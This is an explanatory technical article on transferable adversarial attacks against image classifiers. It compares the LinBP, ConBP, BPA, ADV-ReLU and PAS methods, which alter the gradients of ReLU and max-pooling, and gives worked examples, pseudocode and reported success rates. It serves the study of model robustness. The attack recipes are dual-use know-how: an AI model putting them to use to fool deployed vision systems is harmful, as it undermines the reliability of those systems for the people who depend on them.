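# Linear and smooth replacements for ReLU and max-pooling gradients in transferable adversarial attacks

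## Transfer attacks and what ReLU and max-pooling do to the gradient

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For an image classifier, the change is a small number added to or subtracted from each pixel value. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute a suitable change directly, because the backpropagation used to train a network also gives the derivative of its error with respect to every pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and can at best send in images and read the answers.

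In a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights of the network they want to fool (the victim), so they compute the perturbation on a network they can inspect (the surrogate) and submit the perturbed image to the victim. This works surprisingly often. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained an ensemble of twelve networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Perturbations aimed at one of the twelve gave the ensemble an error rate of 87.9%, compared with 91.1% for perturbations aimed at all twelve. The networks differed only in their random seeds, though, and the pixel changes were large.

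The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 0.03 is a little under 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. The transfer success rate is the share of images that the victim classified correctly before the perturbation and misclassifies after it. In a targeted attack, an image counts only if the victim assigns it to the attacker's chosen class.

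Attacks transfer less often when the perturbation budget is small and the victim's design differs from the surrogate's. In *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Guo, Li and Chen (2020) ran a standard attack at ε = 0.03 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with the convolutional network VGG-19 as surrogate. The attack fooled VGG-19 on 99.96% of images, a wide ResNet on 64.32%, and a PyramidNet trained with heavy data augmentation on 16.60%. Three methods, LinBP, ConBP and BPA, are designed to narrow this gap by replacing the derivatives of ReLU and max-pooling in the surrogate's gradient computation.

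### From a gradient to a perturbation

Let L(x, y) be the surrogate's loss on image x with correct label y, and ∇L its gradient with respect to the pixels. The attacker tries to maximize the loss within the budget. Below, α is the step size, and Clip limits every pixel to the valid range and to within ε of its original value.

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L(x, y)). It takes a single step that moves pixels by the whole budget.
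- I-FGSM, its iterative version: xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α·sign(∇L(xₜ, y))), starting from the original image. It takes many small steps, each with a fresh gradient.
- PGD, projected gradient descent: the I-FGSM rule, started from a random point inside the budget.
- MI-FGSM, with momentum: gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y)/‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₁, then xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α·sign(gₜ₊₁)). The factor μ sets how much of the earlier directions carries over.
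- VMI-FGSM, with variance tuning: the MI-FGSM rule, except that ∇L(xₜ, y) + vₜ takes the place of ∇L(xₜ, y). The correction vₜ is the average gradient over random points near the previous iterate, minus the gradient at that iterate.

For a targeted attack, the label y becomes the chosen class and the step goes down the loss instead of up.

More steps make an attack stronger on the surrogate, but it is less clear whether they also help on the victim. In *Backpropagating Smoothly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, the paper that proposed ConBP, Zhang, Benz and colleagues describe I-FGSM as stronger than FGSM on the surrogate but worse at transferring. In Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, however, I-FGSM transferred better. At ε = 0.03, it fooled the wide ResNet on 64.32% of images, compared with 39.52% for FGSM. Guo and colleagues say only that single-step attacks "sometimes"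 transfer better.

All five rules take their direction from the surrogate's gradient, so an attacker can change how the surrogate computes ∇L without changing any of the rules.

### Gates in the backward pass

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, outputs max(0, a) for an input a. Take a network with two hidden layers of such units, weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃, and σ for ReLU applied to each entry:

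f(x) = W₃ᵀ σ(W₂ᵀ σ(W₁ᵀ x))

The chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the image as

∇ₓL = W₁ M₁ W₂ M₂ W₃ ∇_f L

where ∇_f L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's output. Each ReLU layer inserts a diagonal matrix M. Its entry for a unit is 1 if that unit's input was positive in the forward pass and 0 otherwise. These entries are the gates. Delete M₁ and M₂ and the remaining product is the gradient path of a purely linear network.

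Suppose four ReLU units receive the inputs 0.8, −0.1, 2.3 and −1.5. The diagonal of M is then (1, 0, 1, 0). If the gradient arriving from the layer above is (0.5, 2.0, −1.0, 0.3), the gradient passed back towards the image is (0.5, 0, −1.0, 0). The largest entry, 2.0, becomes zero because its unit's input is just below zero. A change to the image that raised this input from −0.1 to +0.1 would restore the 2.0 in full.

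Max-pooling is harsher on the gradient than ReLU. A 2×2 max-pooling layer replaces each block of four values with the largest. Only that value affects the output, so its derivative is 1 and the other three derivatives are 0. For a block holding 0.2, 1.4, 1.3 and 0.5, the whole gradient goes to the position of the 1.4, and the position of the 1.3 gets none, even though the two values are close. When the blocks do not overlap, at least three quarters of the entries in the gradient array are zero after backpropagation through the layer. The fraction of pixels with zero gradient can be smaller, because the convolutions closer to the input spread each remaining entry over a neighbourhood.

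These zeros are all correct. A closed ReLU has no influence on the output, and a sufficiently small change to the image leaves it closed. But the gradient is exact only within the region of images where every gate keeps its setting. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, worked out where those regions begin and end along a straight line between two images. In a network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, the gradient is constant within each piece of the line. An attack moves the image a distance set by ε, which may cross many of these boundaries, and it must also work on a victim model whose gates switch at different boundaries.

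### The linearity hypothesis and its critics

These borders play little part in the oldest explanation of transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues began with a linear classifier, which scores an image by the dot product w·x of weights and pixels. Adding ε·sign(w) to the image raises the score by εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average absolute value of the weights. Each pixel changes by at most ε, but the increase in the score grows with n. They argued that modern networks behave linearly enough to share this weakness, because designers choose near-linear components such as ReLU to make training easier.

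On this view, adversarial examples transfer for two reasons. First, a perturbation raises another model's loss if it is large enough and has a positive dot product with that model's loss gradient, so many directions work. Second, networks trained on the same task all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, which would explain why they often make the same mistake on the same perturbed image.

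They tested this with perturbations computed on a deep network of maxout units, each of which outputs the largest of several linear functions. Two shallow models then classified the perturbed images: a softmax classifier, which is linear up to its final normalisation, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose response fades with distance from a stored centre. On images that the maxout network got wrong, the softmax model predicted the same wrong class 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of that difference came from the RBF network making fewer errors. Among images that both the maxout network and the shallow model got wrong, the figures were 84.6% and 54.3%. The linear model still matched the maxout network more often, but the RBF network's 54.3% is far above chance with ten classes. The paper attributes this to a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour, and acknowledges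 that the hypothesis leaves some of the shared mistakes unexplained.

Zhang and colleagues list four works against the hypothesis. The fullest critique is Tanay and Griffin's *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), which calls the dimension argument "unconvincing". They argue that the change in score grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score itself, and the ratio stays the same if weights and pixels keep the same distribution. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28×28 to 200×200, retrained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and found the perturbations no less visible than before. They also built two classes of image that differ only in whether the right half is black or white. A linear classifier separates these perfectly, and the only way to fool it is to turn the right half visibly grey and then the other colour. Where linear models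 do have adversarial examples, as on MNIST, the perturbation is easy to see and looks like the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas perturbations for a deep network on photographs look like fine noise. These findings bear more on why adversarial examples exist than on why they transfer.

The second item on the list, *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015), compares logistic regression with a convolutional network on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues report that the shallow model was "just as vulnerable". Tabacof and Valle conclude that it "seems no more susceptible", and their abstract says it seems more robust, which counts more strongly against the hypothesis. But Goodfellow and colleagues had found the opposite order with FGSM at ε = 0.25, with error rates of 99.9% for a shallow softmax model and 89.4% for a maxout network. The two comparisons use different measures,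 and neither settles much. Tabacof and Valle searched for the smallest distortion that fooled the model and then tested its stability under random noise, while FGSM at a fixed budget is by construction well suited to attacking a linear model.

Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the linear pieces along the line from an image to its FGSM-perturbed version. If the linearity hypothesis held strictly, there would be only one. They found many, and more than along a random direction. In one set of results for normally trained networks, the median ratio of FGSM to random counts was 1.36. They accept that strict linearity is too demanding a test and that a roughly constant gradient along the line would be enough. But when they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients further along, the mean error was more than 250%. They also found that networks trained to resist attack have up to five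 times fewer pieces for the same change of input, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that too much linearity causes the weakness.

*Mixup Inference* (Pang, Xu and Zhu, 2019) is only loosely related to this topic. It builds a defence on mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and makes it more linear between training examples and somewhat more robust. This linearity spans distant images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues were concerned with linearity in the small neighbourhood of one image.

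LinBP revived the hypothesis. Guo and colleagues treat gradients that ignore some ReLUs as a way to exploit it, and Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper to dispute that interpretation.

### One function forward, another backward

Computing a network's output with one function and its gradient with another predates its use in transfer attacks. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, needed to train units that output exactly 0 or 1. The derivative of such a unit is zero almost everywhere, so ordinary backpropagation can't train it. Their straight-through estimator copies the gradient at the unit's output to its input, as though the threshold were not there. *MuProp* (2015) describes this estimator as biased but low in variance, meaning that its estimates are wrong on average but vary little from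 sample to sample.

The backward function can also vary with the input. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) simulates reactions by hard random choices in the forward pass and differentiates through a smoothed version of those choices. For ReLU, a result of Bengio and colleagues suggests using the sigmoid as the backward function. If random noise from a logistic distribution is added to a ReLU's input a, the unit's gate is open with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which is the sigmoid. The unit's average output is log(1 + eᵃ), known as softplus, and its derivative is also the sigmoid. The sigmoid is thus the average of the hard gate under this noise. This holds for a single unit with its own noise source, and does not imply that smoothing every gate in a deep network gives the average of the whole network's gradient.

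Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) brought the idea to adversarial attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Several defences cleaned the image with a step g before passing it to the classifier f, and g had no usable derivative. Since g(x) ≈ x, the attacker can run g as normal in the forward pass and treat it as the identity in the backward pass, which amounts to evaluating the gradient of f at the cleaned image. The general method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), works for any layer that lacks a usable derivative, by substituting a similar differentiable function in the backward pass. The substitution has to be limited to the backward pass, because using the approximation in both directions was many times less effective against one defence and useless against another. Seven of the nine defences examined in the paper relied on unusable gradients,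 and the paper's attacks, including BPDA, broke six of these completely and one partially. BPDA remains in use, and *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) treats it as a popular test for defences that clean images with a diffusion model.

Athalye and colleagues note in a footnote that BPDA also suits networks that are already differentiable, if it gives a more useful gradient. Changing the gates of an ordinary ReLU network is an example. Their attacks are white-box, so a gradient is useful if following it raises the loss of the network it came from, whereas a transfer attack needs a gradient that is useful against a different network.

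There are two possible explanations for why a false derivative might do that better than the true one. The first is gradient noise. Zhang and colleagues suspect that hard gates make the surrogate's gradient jump when the input changes slightly, and that smoother gates would steady it. The second is gradient agreement, meaning that the altered gradient is closer, by cosine similarity, to the victim's gradient for the same image. Guo and colleagues touch on this idea when they warn that a surrogate that predicts poorly has gradients unlike the victim's.

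## The replacement derivatives, with worked numbers

LinBP, ConBP and BPA change the factor by which ReLU multiplies the gradient in the backward pass. BPA also changes how max-pooling divides the gradient among its inputs. All three leave the forward pass unchanged, so the surrogate produces the same activations, prediction and loss as before and needs no retraining.

Write z for the input to a ReLU and s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for the sigmoid. The gates are then:

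- exact ReLU: 1 if z > 0, otherwise 0
- LinBP: 1
- ConBP: s(βz), where β is a positive constant
- BPA: s(z)·(1 + z·(1 − s(z)))

The table gives their values at a few inputs, with β = 0.5 for ConBP.

| z | Exact ReLU | LinBP | ConBP | BPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 1 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| −3 | 0 | 1 | 0.18 | −0.09 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
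| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 1.03 |

An attacker can use a replacement gate at every ReLU or only at some. By default, all three methods use replacement gates in the later layers and keep exact gates in the earlier ones.

### LinBP and its rescaling

Guo and colleagues cut the network in two at a chosen layer. Below the cut, every ReLU keeps its exact gate, and above it every gate is 1. Take the network with two hidden layers introduced earlier, whose exact gradient is W₁M₁W₂M₂W₃∇_f L. A cut between the two ReLU layers gives

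W₁ M₁ W₂ W₃ ∇_f L

The product no longer contains M₂ but still contains M₁. The last factor, ∇_f L, still comes from the ordinary forward pass, so the surrogate's actual prediction determines the weight of each class score.

If the part above the cut is a plain stack of layers without max-pooling, the product of its weight matrices is the same for every image. Gradients then differ between images only because ∇_f L differs or different gates are open below the cut. Guo and colleagues applied the rule to the last two blocks of convolutions in VGG-19 and the last eight residual blocks in ResNet-50. For simplicity, they changed only one type of ReLU in each of those residual blocks.

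Residual blocks need a correction. Such a block adds the output of a small sub-network, the main branch, to an unchanged copy of its own input, which travels along a skip connection. With u for the block's input, A and B for the branch's two weight matrices, and σ for ReLU as before, the output is

u + Bᵀ σ(Aᵀ u)

The exact derivative is I + A M B, where the identity matrix I comes from the skip connection and M holds the gates. LinBP deletes M, which leaves I + A B. In later layers most of the gates may be 0, so deleting M can make the branch's derivative much larger, and a smaller share of the gradient then flows through the skip connection. Guo and colleagues wanted to avoid that because earlier work on residual networks had found that it helps to send a larger share through the skip connection. The skip gradient method (SGM) does this by multiplying the branch's gradient by a constant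 below 1.

Their remedy is to use I + α A B, with

α = ‖A M B‖ / ‖A B‖

Suppose the exact branch derivative has norm 0.6 and the linearised one has norm 1.5. Then α is 0.6/1.5 = 0.4, which scales the linearised derivative down to norm 0.6 but leaves its direction unchanged. Each block's α is computed from its gradients, so the attacker doesn't tune it. If every unit in a branch is open, M is the identity, α is 1, and the block's backward pass is the ordinary one. The rescaling is easy to combine with SGM by using I + λαAB, with λ between 0 and 1.

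### The smooth gates of ConBP and BPA

ConBP's gate is the derivative of the softplus function (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βz)), where the constant β controls how sharply the function bends. This derivative is s(βz). Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.5, which makes the gate rise very gradually, reaching only 0.73 at z = 2. As β grows, the gate approaches ReLU's hard step. Reducing β amounts to averaging the hard gate over wider random noise, as in the result by Bengio and colleagues.

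As β approaches zero, the gate approaches a constant, so Zhang and colleagues call LinBP a special case of their method. However, the constant is 1/2, whereas LinBP's gate is 1. In a plain stack of layers, this makes no difference to the attacks described earlier, because halving the gradient at each of n modified layers multiplies the whole gradient by 1/2ⁿ, and taking the sign discards that factor. In a residual network, the branch is halved but the skip connection isn't, so the gradient's direction changes unless the attacker also applies LinBP's rescaling, which cancels the factor. Zhang and colleagues ran ResNet-50 both with and without the rescaling.

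*Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Tong and He, 2023) introduced BPA, whose gate is the derivative of the sigmoid linear unit (SiLU), z·s(z). Wang and colleagues wanted a gate that depends on the size of z, avoids extreme values, and behaves much like ReLU's when z is outside the range from −5 to 5. They chose SiLU from the ReLU-like functions because its derivative is smooth and less prone to flattening out (saturation). These reasons make SiLU a plausible choice but don't show that it is the best one.

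Unlike ConBP's gate, the SiLU derivative doesn't rise steadily from 0 to 1. It exceeds 1 above z ≈ 1.28, with a peak of about 1.10 near z = 2.4, and is negative below z ≈ −1.28, with a minimum of about −0.10 near z = −2.4. A negative gate reverses the gradient, so for units well below their threshold, BPA sends back a small signal with the opposite sign to LinBP's and ConBP's. BPA's gate is still closer to the exact one than ConBP's is at β = 0.5 for every input in the table.

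### Three units and one step

A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three ReLUs is enough to show how the rules can disagree. The input weights of the three units are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Raising x₁ therefore raises the first and third pre-activations, and raising x₂ raises the second and third. The loss is

L = ReLU(z₁) + 2·ReLU(z₂) − ReLU(z₃)

so the upstream gradients, which arrive at the units from above, are 1, 2 and −1. At the starting point the pre-activations are 0.5, −0.2 and −3. Only the first unit is open, and the loss is 0.5.

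The gradient at the inputs is the sum, over the three units, of each unit's weight vector times its upstream gradient and its gate. With β = 0.5, ConBP's gates are 0.562, 0.475 and 0.182. The entry for x₁ is 1 × 0.562 − 1 × 0.182 = 0.38, and the entry for x₂ is 2 × 0.475 − 1 × 0.182 = 0.77. The attacker then moves each input by 0.3 in the direction of its entry's sign, or leaves it unchanged if the entry is zero.

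| Rule | Gates | Gradient at (x₁, x₂) | Loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ReLU | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 0.8 |
| LinBP | 1, 1, 1 | (0, 1) | 0.7 |
| ConBP, β = 0.5 | 0.56, 0.48, 0.18 | (0.38, 0.77) | 1.0 |
| BPA | 0.74, 0.40, −0.09 | (0.83, 0.89) | 1.0 |

The exact gradient falls short because of the second unit. This unit has the largest upstream gradient and is only 0.2 below its threshold, so a step of 0.3 opens it and adds 0.2 to the loss. But its exact gate is 0, so the exact gradient doesn't indicate that x₂ should move.

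LinBP includes the second unit, but it also wrongly gives full weight to the third, which is at −3 and would reach only −2.4 even if both inputs rose by 0.3. The third unit's −1 cancels the first unit's +1, so x₁ does not change. The two smooth rules give substantial weight to the unit just below its threshold and little to the one far below. They raise both inputs and reach the highest loss possible with a step of this size.

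This example illustrates the mechanism and is not evidence about real networks. Small changes to the numbers reverse the result. If the third upstream gradient is −4 instead of −1, ConBP lowers x₁ and the loss falls to 0.4. LinBP lowers both inputs and the loss falls to 0.2, while the exact gradient still reaches 0.8. BPA still reaches 1.0 because its gate at −3 is close to zero. If the third upstream gradient is +10, BPA lowers both inputs and ends at 0.2, while LinBP and ConBP reach 1.0.

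The result also depends on the step size. With the original upstream gradients and a step of 0.1, no perturbation can open the second unit. The exact gradient, ConBP and BPA then all reach 0.6, and LinBP stays at 0.5. A replacement can beat the exact gradient on the surrogate only if the step is long enough to switch some gates. The example has no victim model, so it can't show whether a step that works better on the surrogate also works better on other models.

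In this single-layer example, ConBP's gradient is exactly what the attacker would get by replacing the three ReLUs with softplus units and differentiating as usual. In a deeper network the two gradients differ, because ConBP keeps the real ReLUs in the forward pass, so the upper gates receive different inputs than they would in a softplus network.

### Sharing the gradient of a pooling window

A max-pooling window sends its whole gradient to its largest value. BPA divides the gradient among all the values in the window instead. A value v gets the share

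e^(t·v) / Σ e^(t·v′)

where the sum runs over every value v′ in the window. This is the softmax function, and its shares always add up to 1. Wang and colleagues chose it partly for that reason, to keep the change to the gradient small.

Take a window with the values 2.0, 1.9, 0.5 and 0:

| Rule | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard max-pooling | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax, t = 10 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
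| Softmax, t = 1 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Softmax, t = 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At t = 10 the runner-up, only 0.1 behind, gets about a quarter of the gradient, and the two small values get practically none. At t = 1 the top two get nearly equal shares. Wang and colleagues call t a temperature, but t multiplies the values, so raising it brings the shares closer to hard pooling. The usual softmax temperature divides the values and has the opposite effect.

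They use t = 10 for ResNet-50 and t = 1 for VGG-19. These settings aren't directly comparable in smoothness, because the shares depend only on t and the differences between values in a window. Doubling every value has the same effect as doubling t, so the same t makes the shares more unequal in a network with larger activations.

Pooling windows can overlap, as in ResNet-50, whose only max-pooling layer uses 3×3 windows placed two positions apart. A value in several windows receives the sum of their gradients, each multiplied by the value's share in that window. If its shares in two windows are 0.73 and 0.10, and the gradients arriving at those windows are 2 and −1, it receives 0.73 × 2 − 0.10 × 1 = 1.36.

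BPA smooths max-pooling in the way that ConBP smooths ReLU. ReLU is the maximum of z and 0. Applying the pooling rule's softmax formula to the pair (z, 0), with β in place of t, gives z a share of e^(βz)/(e^(βz) + 1), which equals s(βz), ConBP's gate. BPA uses a different kind of function for ReLU itself.

### A layer with two functions

In code, each rule replaces a layer with one that has separate forward and backward functions. In the sketch below, g is the gradient arriving from the layer above.

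```
ReLU layer
  forward(z):
      store z
      return max(0, z)
  backward(g):
      if LinBP:  gate = 1
      if ConBP:  gate = sigmoid(beta * z)
      if BPA:    gate = sigmoid(z) * (1 + z * (1 - sigmoid(z)))
      return gate * g

Max-pooling window, BPA only
  forward(v):
      store v
      return max(v)
  backward(g):
      share = exp(t * v) / sum(exp(t * v))
      return share * g
```

The sketch omits LinBP's rescaling, which needs the derivative of a whole residual branch. It also treats one pooling window at a time, so if windows overlap, the program must add up their contributions. The rest of the attack code stays the same.

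The gates and shares depend on the stored activations, not on g, so if the attacker reverses the sign of the loss, the modified gradient changes sign, as an exact gradient would. This is convenient for targeted attacks, which lower the loss.

### Two related methods

ADV-ReLU, which Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Gradient for White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed in the same year as LinBP, changes far fewer gates and does look at g. It targets two errors that an exact gate can cause when an attacker tries to raise the loss:

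- "Wrong blocking" affects a unit just below its threshold with a large positive upstream gradient. Raising the unit's input would soon increase the loss, but the closed gate hides this. The second unit in the worked example is such a case.
- "Over transmission" affects a unit just above its threshold with a strongly negative upstream gradient. Lowering its input increases the loss only until the unit closes, which happens almost at once, yet the open gate passes the gradient back in full.

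For the first error, the algorithm scores each closed unit that has a positive upstream gradient as c·z + g, then opens the gates of the highest-scoring fraction. For the second, it scores each open unit that has a negative upstream gradient as −(c·z + g), then closes the gates of the highest-scoring fraction. The constant c balances closeness to the threshold against the size of the gradient. Liu and colleagues normally set c to 1 and the fraction to 0.01, so 100 gates change out of 10,000 candidates.

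In the worked example, the second unit is the only candidate for either correction. If the algorithm opens its gate, the gates become (1, 1, 0), the gradient becomes (1, 2), and the step reaches a loss of 1.0. The third unit, which distorted LinBP's gradient, isn't a candidate because its upstream gradient is negative.

Liu and colleagues decided against replacing ReLU's derivative everywhere with that of a smoother function, arguing that this would introduce many gradients that don't match the originals and badly disturb the backward pass. This is a serious objection to ConBP and BPA in a white-box attack, but a weaker one in a transfer attack, where the gradient has to work on a different network.

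ADV-ReLU picks its candidates by the sign of g, so its gradient only works for raising a loss. Reversing the sign of the loss changes which units qualify. In the worked example, the first and third units would qualify instead of the second. To lower a loss, an attacker must therefore negate it first and then raise the negated loss.

The white-box gains were mostly modest. The average Euclidean length of the perturbation fell by 3.8% for I-FGSM on Inception-v3 and grew slightly for an optimisation-based attack on two other networks. When Liu and colleagues tested transfer from the surrogate Inception-ResNet-v2 to Inception-v4, the method raised I-FGSM's success rate from 77.7% to 84.7%, but the budget was ε = 0.3, ten times the 0.03 used in the CIFAR-10 runs described earlier.

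A later method widens the set of derivatives that an attacker can alter and lets a search choose among them. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Backpropagation Path Search On Adversarial Transferability*, group LinBP, ConBP and SGM together as attacks that reroute the surrogate's backward pass. Their complaint is that people set these routes by hand and leave the convolutions untouched. Their own method, PAS, modifies three kinds of component:

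- In a residual block, a weight γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the gradient of the main branch, as in SGM.
- In a convolution, PAS splits the kernel into a fixed part that just sums the input channels and a remainder. A weight γ multiplies only the gradient of the remainder. At γ = 1 the gradient is exact.
- For ReLU, PAS writes the output as α̂·(z + ReLU(−z)) + (1 − α̂)·ReLU(z), where α̂ is the norm of the gates divided by the norm of the inputs. It serves as a cheap estimate of LinBP's α.

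The ReLU formula gives the correct output for any α̂ because z + ReLU(−z) equals ReLU(z). Ordinary differentiation of the whole expression also returns the exact gate, so the formula changes the gradient only if the backward pass treats ReLU(−z) as a constant, as PAS does explicitly with the leftover terms in its other two components. The gate is then 1 for an open unit and α̂ for a closed one. In the worked example, α̂ is 0.33, the gradient is (0.67, 0.33), and the step reaches 1.0. Unlike the smooth gates, this gate has the same value for a unit at −0.2 as for a unit at −3.

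Xu and colleagues choose the weights γ with Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new trial based on earlier results. They run 2,000 trials per surrogate. In each trial, they perturb 256 images with a single gradient step and count how many fool VGG-19, a separate network that the attacker can also inspect. The search takes about twenty times as much computation as a 10-step attack on 1,000 images, but the attacker runs it only once per surrogate.

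In the breakdown of the method, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the full search reached an average success rate of 83.94% across victim models, compared with 29.43% for randomly sampled weights. Searching only the residual weights gave 48.21%, and searching only the convolution weights gave 65.85%. The breakdown has no run with the ReLU rule alone, so it doesn't show how much that rule contributes.

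PAS selects a backward pass by its success on another network. When Xu and colleagues scored the trials on the surrogate itself, ResNet-50, instead of VGG-19, the average was still 80.37%. Other scoring networks gave between 83.65% and 88.17%, so using a second network added only about three to eight percentage points.

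## Attack experiments on ReLU: linear against smooth derivatives

In their main test of LinBP, Guo and colleagues attacked 5,000 ImageNet images drawn at random from those that all five victim models classified correctly. The victims were Inception v3, DenseNet, MobileNet v2, SENet and PNASNet. The surrogate was ResNet-50, and LinBP used linear gates in its last eight residual blocks. The attack was I-FGSM with 300 steps of size 1/255. At ε = 0.05, the average transfer success rate across the victims was 38.64% with the exact gradient and 75.53% with LinBP.

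### LinBP and its rivals

The same experiment included SGM and two other earlier methods for improving transfer:

- TAP (transferable adversarial perturbations) tries to disturb the surrogate's intermediate activations at several layers at once, mostly with low-frequency changes to the image.
- ILA (the intermediate-level attack) starts from a finished perturbation, takes the direction in which it moved the activations at one layer, and pushes them as far as possible in that direction.

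| Average transfer success | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 22.18% | 38.64% | 63.08% |
| with SGM | 32.03% | 52.12% | 81.40% |
| with TAP | 33.78% | 64.12% | 94.09% |
| with ILA | 40.98% | 67.76% | 93.16% |
| with LinBP | 46.24% | 75.53% | 96.89% |

Guo and colleagues gave the competing methods reasonable settings. They used the best of nine values for SGM's constant, ran ILA for 100 steps instead of its default 10, and applied LinBP from the same layer as ILA. LinBP still had the highest success rate on every victim model at every perturbation budget. With 5,000 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so sampling noise can't account for LinBP's lead of 5 to 8 points over ILA at the two smaller budgets.

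The methods can also be combined, though their gains overlap. At ε = 0.05, adding SGM to LinBP raised the average to 78.88%, adding ILA raised it to 83.62%, and adding both raised it to 84.72%. LinBP also raised DI²-FGSM, an attack that randomly varies the input at each step, from 52.22% to 79.95%.

On CIFAR-10, with VGG-19 as the surrogate and 100 steps, the average success rate at ε = 0.05 rose from 71.24% to 92.82%, compared with 90.28% for ILA. At ε = 0.03 the gain was larger, from 51.53% to 78.38%, but the attack fooled the PyramidNet trained with heavy augmentation only 41.30% of the time.

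LinBP's gain depends heavily on the number of steps. On ImageNet at ε = 0.05, LinBP raised the average from 36.09% to 39.45% with single-step FGSM, a gain of 3.4 points, compared with 36.9 points with I-FGSM. On CIFAR-10, the single-step gain was 14.7 points (all gains calculated by subtraction). Most of the ImageNet gain appears only when the attacker follows the modified gradient over many steps, so measuring the gradient only at the original image could miss its cause.

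A single LinBP step can also fool the surrogate itself more often than a step along the exact gradient. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, FGSM fooled VGG-19 on 66.68% of images with the exact gradient and 92.50% with LinBP. The reason may be that, as in the three-unit example, a long step can open gates that are closed at the start. Guo and colleagues offer a similar explanation when they describe LinBP as a case of BPDA.

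### Where to place the cut, and what the reviewers asked

LinBP's main setting is the position of the cut. A cut near the output changes few gates, so the attack stays close to ordinary I-FGSM. Moving it towards the image removes more gradient truncation but also discards more information about which units were active. Guo and colleagues moved the cut through VGG-19 and ResNet-50, varied ILA's layer in the same way, and attacked three victim models on each dataset. Both methods were sensitive to position, and at suitable positions LinBP did about as well as ILA or better.

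One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted Guo and colleagues' paper, had asked why LinBP changed only the last two blocks of VGG-19. The sweep provides an empirical answer, but no rule for choosing which layers to change on a new surrogate without testing several options.

Another reviewer objected to the choice of experiments, calling a budget of 0.1 "simply too high" and asking for the more common 16/255, 8/255 and 4/255. The original submission also had only one surrogate per dataset, no momentum baseline and no targeted attacks. Guo and colleagues responded with experiments on all four points. With a momentum attack at ε = 16/255 and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LinBP raised the average from 58.67% to 87.50%. They also added ResNet-18 as a surrogate on CIFAR-10 and Inception v3 on ImageNet.

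In the published untargeted runs at these budgets, LinBP beat ILA on average for all four surrogates, except with Inception v3 at ε = 4/255, where ILA reached 22.96% and LinBP 19.90%.

The reviewer still wanted the added surrogates and budgets in the main tables, but Guo and colleagues left them in the supplement. The meta-review of their paper recorded a consensus that the experiments were complete and sufficiently robust.

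A further objection concerned the linearity hypothesis. One reviewer read Goodfellow and colleagues as using linearity mainly to explain why adversarial examples exist and why one perturbation can work on many images given to the same network. On this reading, transfer between networks instead occurs because networks trained on the same task learn similar functions. If this reading is right, LinBP's success is only indirect evidence for the hypothesis.

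### The cost on the surrogate

The results of the added targeted attacks differed greatly between surrogates. Guo and colleagues used PGD as the baseline for these attacks, and the table gives success rates at ε = 16/255.

| Surrogate | Method | Success on the surrogate | Average on the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | PGD | 100.00% | 0.23% |
| ResNet-50 | with ILA | 27.98% | 0.47% |
| ResNet-50 | with LinBP | 99.16% | 6.74% |
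| Inception v3 | PGD | 99.98% | 0.14% |
| Inception v3 | with ILA | 2.02% | 0.43% |
| Inception v3 | with LinBP | 4.26% | 0.33% |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LinBP's success rate on that network was less than one percentage point below PGD's. Its attacks transferred far more often than PGD's, although the transfer rate was still low at 6.74%. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, LinBP almost never reached the chosen class, even on Inception v3 itself. Its average success rate on the victim models was 0.33%, or about 17 images in 5,000.

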